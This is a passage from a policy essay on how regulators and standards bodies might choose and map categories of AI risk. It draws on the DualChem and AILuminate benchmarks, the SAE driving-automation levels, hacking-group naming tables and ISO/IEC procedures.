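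Benchmarks can influence standards in turn. MLCommons reports that two other parts of the 42119 series cite its benchmarks as examples. It is also contributing to 42119-8, where it wants to help define what makes a benchmark useful, and it explains its participation by quoting the saying that "standards are made by those in the room." MLCommons has relevant experience, but it also has a stake in the definition.

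### What DualChem counts as dual-use

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark from Scale AI and CAISI, involved fewer people. The two organisations had been partners since February 2025, and, according to FedScoop, the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with.

"Dual-use" here means that people could use the same technology for good or ill. Earlier benchmarks mostly contained openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem contains realistic questions whose purpose is ambiguous. Scale's research lead gave the example of asking how to synthesise a protein, since the same process could produce a useful material or a dangerous one.

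This definition excludes very little on its own, because much of ordinary chemistry could help someone do harm, including how to purify a liquid or store a reactive powder. The useful distinctions come from expert judgements of how severe each question's dual-use potential is, which let an evaluator separate a question whose answer would help a poisoner slightly from one whose answer would remove a serious obstacle.

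Scale tested about 30 models and found that their severity ratings differed significantly from the experts'. The models also didn't refuse more often when they rated the risk high and the benefit low, although the researchers had expected them to. These results suggest that a model shouldn't sort the questions, at least without someone checking its work. They don't show that people can apply the category reliably, which depends mainly on how often two chemists, working separately, give the same question the same rating.

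### Levels of driving automation

In September 2016 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, replaced its own levels of driving automation with those of SAE International, an engineering association. NHTSA had published five levels, numbered 0 to 4, in 2013, and SAE had published six, numbered 0 to 5, the next year. Carmakers and regulators then had two scales with similar numbers and slightly different meanings. NHTSA adopted SAE's definitions in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy for clarity and consistency.

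The scales were close enough to make this fairly easy. Levels 0 to 3 roughly matched, and the main difference was at the top:

| What the car can do | NHTSA, 2013 | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Drive itself with no human backup, but only in certain places or conditions | Level 4 | Level 4 |
| Drive itself anywhere a person could | Level 4 | Level 5 |

SAE's scale split NHTSA's Level 4 in two, so officials had to reconsider only the cars in that level. The distinction was useful because a robotaxi confined to a few mapped streets raises different questions from a car that can go anywhere. NHTSA's levels were also only three years old and were part of a policy statement, so the agency didn't have to rewrite a body of binding rules.

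NHTSA itself decided how to use the levels. Its 2016 policy drew the important line between Levels 2 and 3, where the system takes over monitoring the road from the human. An AI regulator could likewise borrow a list of categories from a standards body, then decide for itself which ones require safeguards.

AI regulators should notice that SAE levels reflect what the manufacturer designed a feature to do, and that nobody measures them in a test. Tesla told California's regulators that its "Full Self-Driving" software was Level 2 because a driver had to supervise it, which kept the software outside the state's rules for testing autonomous vehicles. This was consistent with SAE's definitions, but a classification that depends on the maker's own description lets the maker influence which rules apply. AI developers have similar influence when they judge whether their own models are "High" or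 "Critical".

### Names for hacking groups

Microsoft and CrowdStrike, a security company, dealt with a similar problem by matching their lists of hacking groups instead of merging them. Microsoft names the groups after weather and CrowdStrike after animals, so Microsoft calls one Russian group Midnight Blizzard and CrowdStrike calls it Cozy Bear. Other companies call it APT29. In June 2025 they announced that they would publish a table matching their names, and said they were not trying to create a single naming standard. Their analysts had already matched more than 80 groups.

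Merging the names would have been difficult because each one records a company's conclusion, drawn from the evidence it has collected, that several break-ins are the work of one group. Companies see different victims and tools, so one may find two groups where another finds one. Under a single official name, one of them would have had to give up its conclusion before the evidence had settled the question. A table of matching names lets both keep their conclusions, and lets a customer with reports from each company see that they are probably about the same attackers.

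SAE's levels, by contrast, are definitions, so anyone can adopt them without changing their mind about any fact. This suggests a rough rule for AI. Organisations that use different words for nearly the same thing can merge their categories, but those whose categories rest on different evidence or theories should map them to each other first. Developers already use similar wording for their thresholds for helping a novice with a biological weapon, so they could merge them. Their categories for autonomy, loss of control and misalignment are more like the hacking groups and should be mapped first, because developers disagree about which dangers belong together.

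### Weighing the criteria

An official list has to suit the decision it will inform. I would put this criterion first, because consultation and maintenance can't make up for leaving out a distinction the regulator needs. NHTSA's old Level 4 grouped cars that need a mapped area with cars that don't. Similarly, an official deciding whether a model needs tighter security would not be able to see a jump in its hacking ability using AILuminate's categories.

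Reliable sorting comes next, and committees can test it, for example by sending the same 100 incident reports to several national institutes and comparing the results. The ISO/IEC directives help a little, since time spent on testing between laboratories doesn't count towards a project's deadline, though a committee would have to establish that sorting reports qualifies. Reliability can conflict with fitness. Everyone would agree on whether a model had finished The Last Ones, but the result is only indirect evidence of the harm that concerns a regulator. When the two conflict, a slightly imprecise category that tracks the danger is usually better than an exact one that doesn't, provided that someone other than the developer settles the doubtful cases.

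Standards bodies have a reason to choose a classification early, because switching gets harder over time. Developers revise their frameworks often and few laws yet depend on particular wording, so changing a heading now mostly means editing documents. Later it could mean amending statutes, relabelling years of results and retraining users. But choosing early may also lock in a bad classification. A technical specification is a reasonable compromise, because it gives people something to use while leaving room for a competing classification.

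Mapping between frameworks also takes work, which grows quickly as the number of frameworks increases. Matching the twelve developers' frameworks to one another would take 66 tables (12 × 11 ÷ 2), while matching each to a common reference list would take twelve. Even developers who want to keep their own categories would therefore benefit from an official list, if only as a common reference for mapping.

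Someone also has to keep the list current. IMDA's chief executive, quoted in *Singapore proposes world's first international standard for GenAI testing* (Ler, 2026), wants AI standards to keep pace with the technology and to be representative and inclusive. Under the ISO/IEC directives, a new standard or technical specification can go up to five years before its first review, and a confirmed one can then go up to twelve. A committee may revise it sooner, but the revision needs new drafts and ballots. The Last Ones became nearly too easy for the strongest models about three months after it was first completed. A sensible standard would therefore contain the headings, which should change slowly, and leave the tests and cut-offs to a body that can update them faster. ISO and IEC already allow for this through maintenance agencies and standards kept as databases.

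Who takes part in choosing a list matters most when the list depends on values. Chemists from any country could probably agree on which step in making a nerve agent is hardest, but whether large-scale discrimination belongs beside nerve agents is a question of values, and a small group of engineers has no special authority to answer it. SC 42 does well on national representation. IMDA and Enterprise Singapore expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts at its April 2026 meeting, including delegations from the United States and China. China is not a member of NAAIMES, but it can take part and vote in SC 42.

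Giving every country a seat still doesn't ensure that everyone affected is represented. National bodies are supposed to consider all relevant domestic interests, but drafting takes months of expert time, which a large company can spare more easily than a tenants' group or a patients' charity. Europe's experience suggests that adding more people also slows the work. One way to manage this is to have a broad, slower process decide which harms belong on the list and a small technical group decide how to test for them. The AI Act did roughly that for high-risk systems. Its standards were still late, but this delayed the methods, not the choice of what to regulate.
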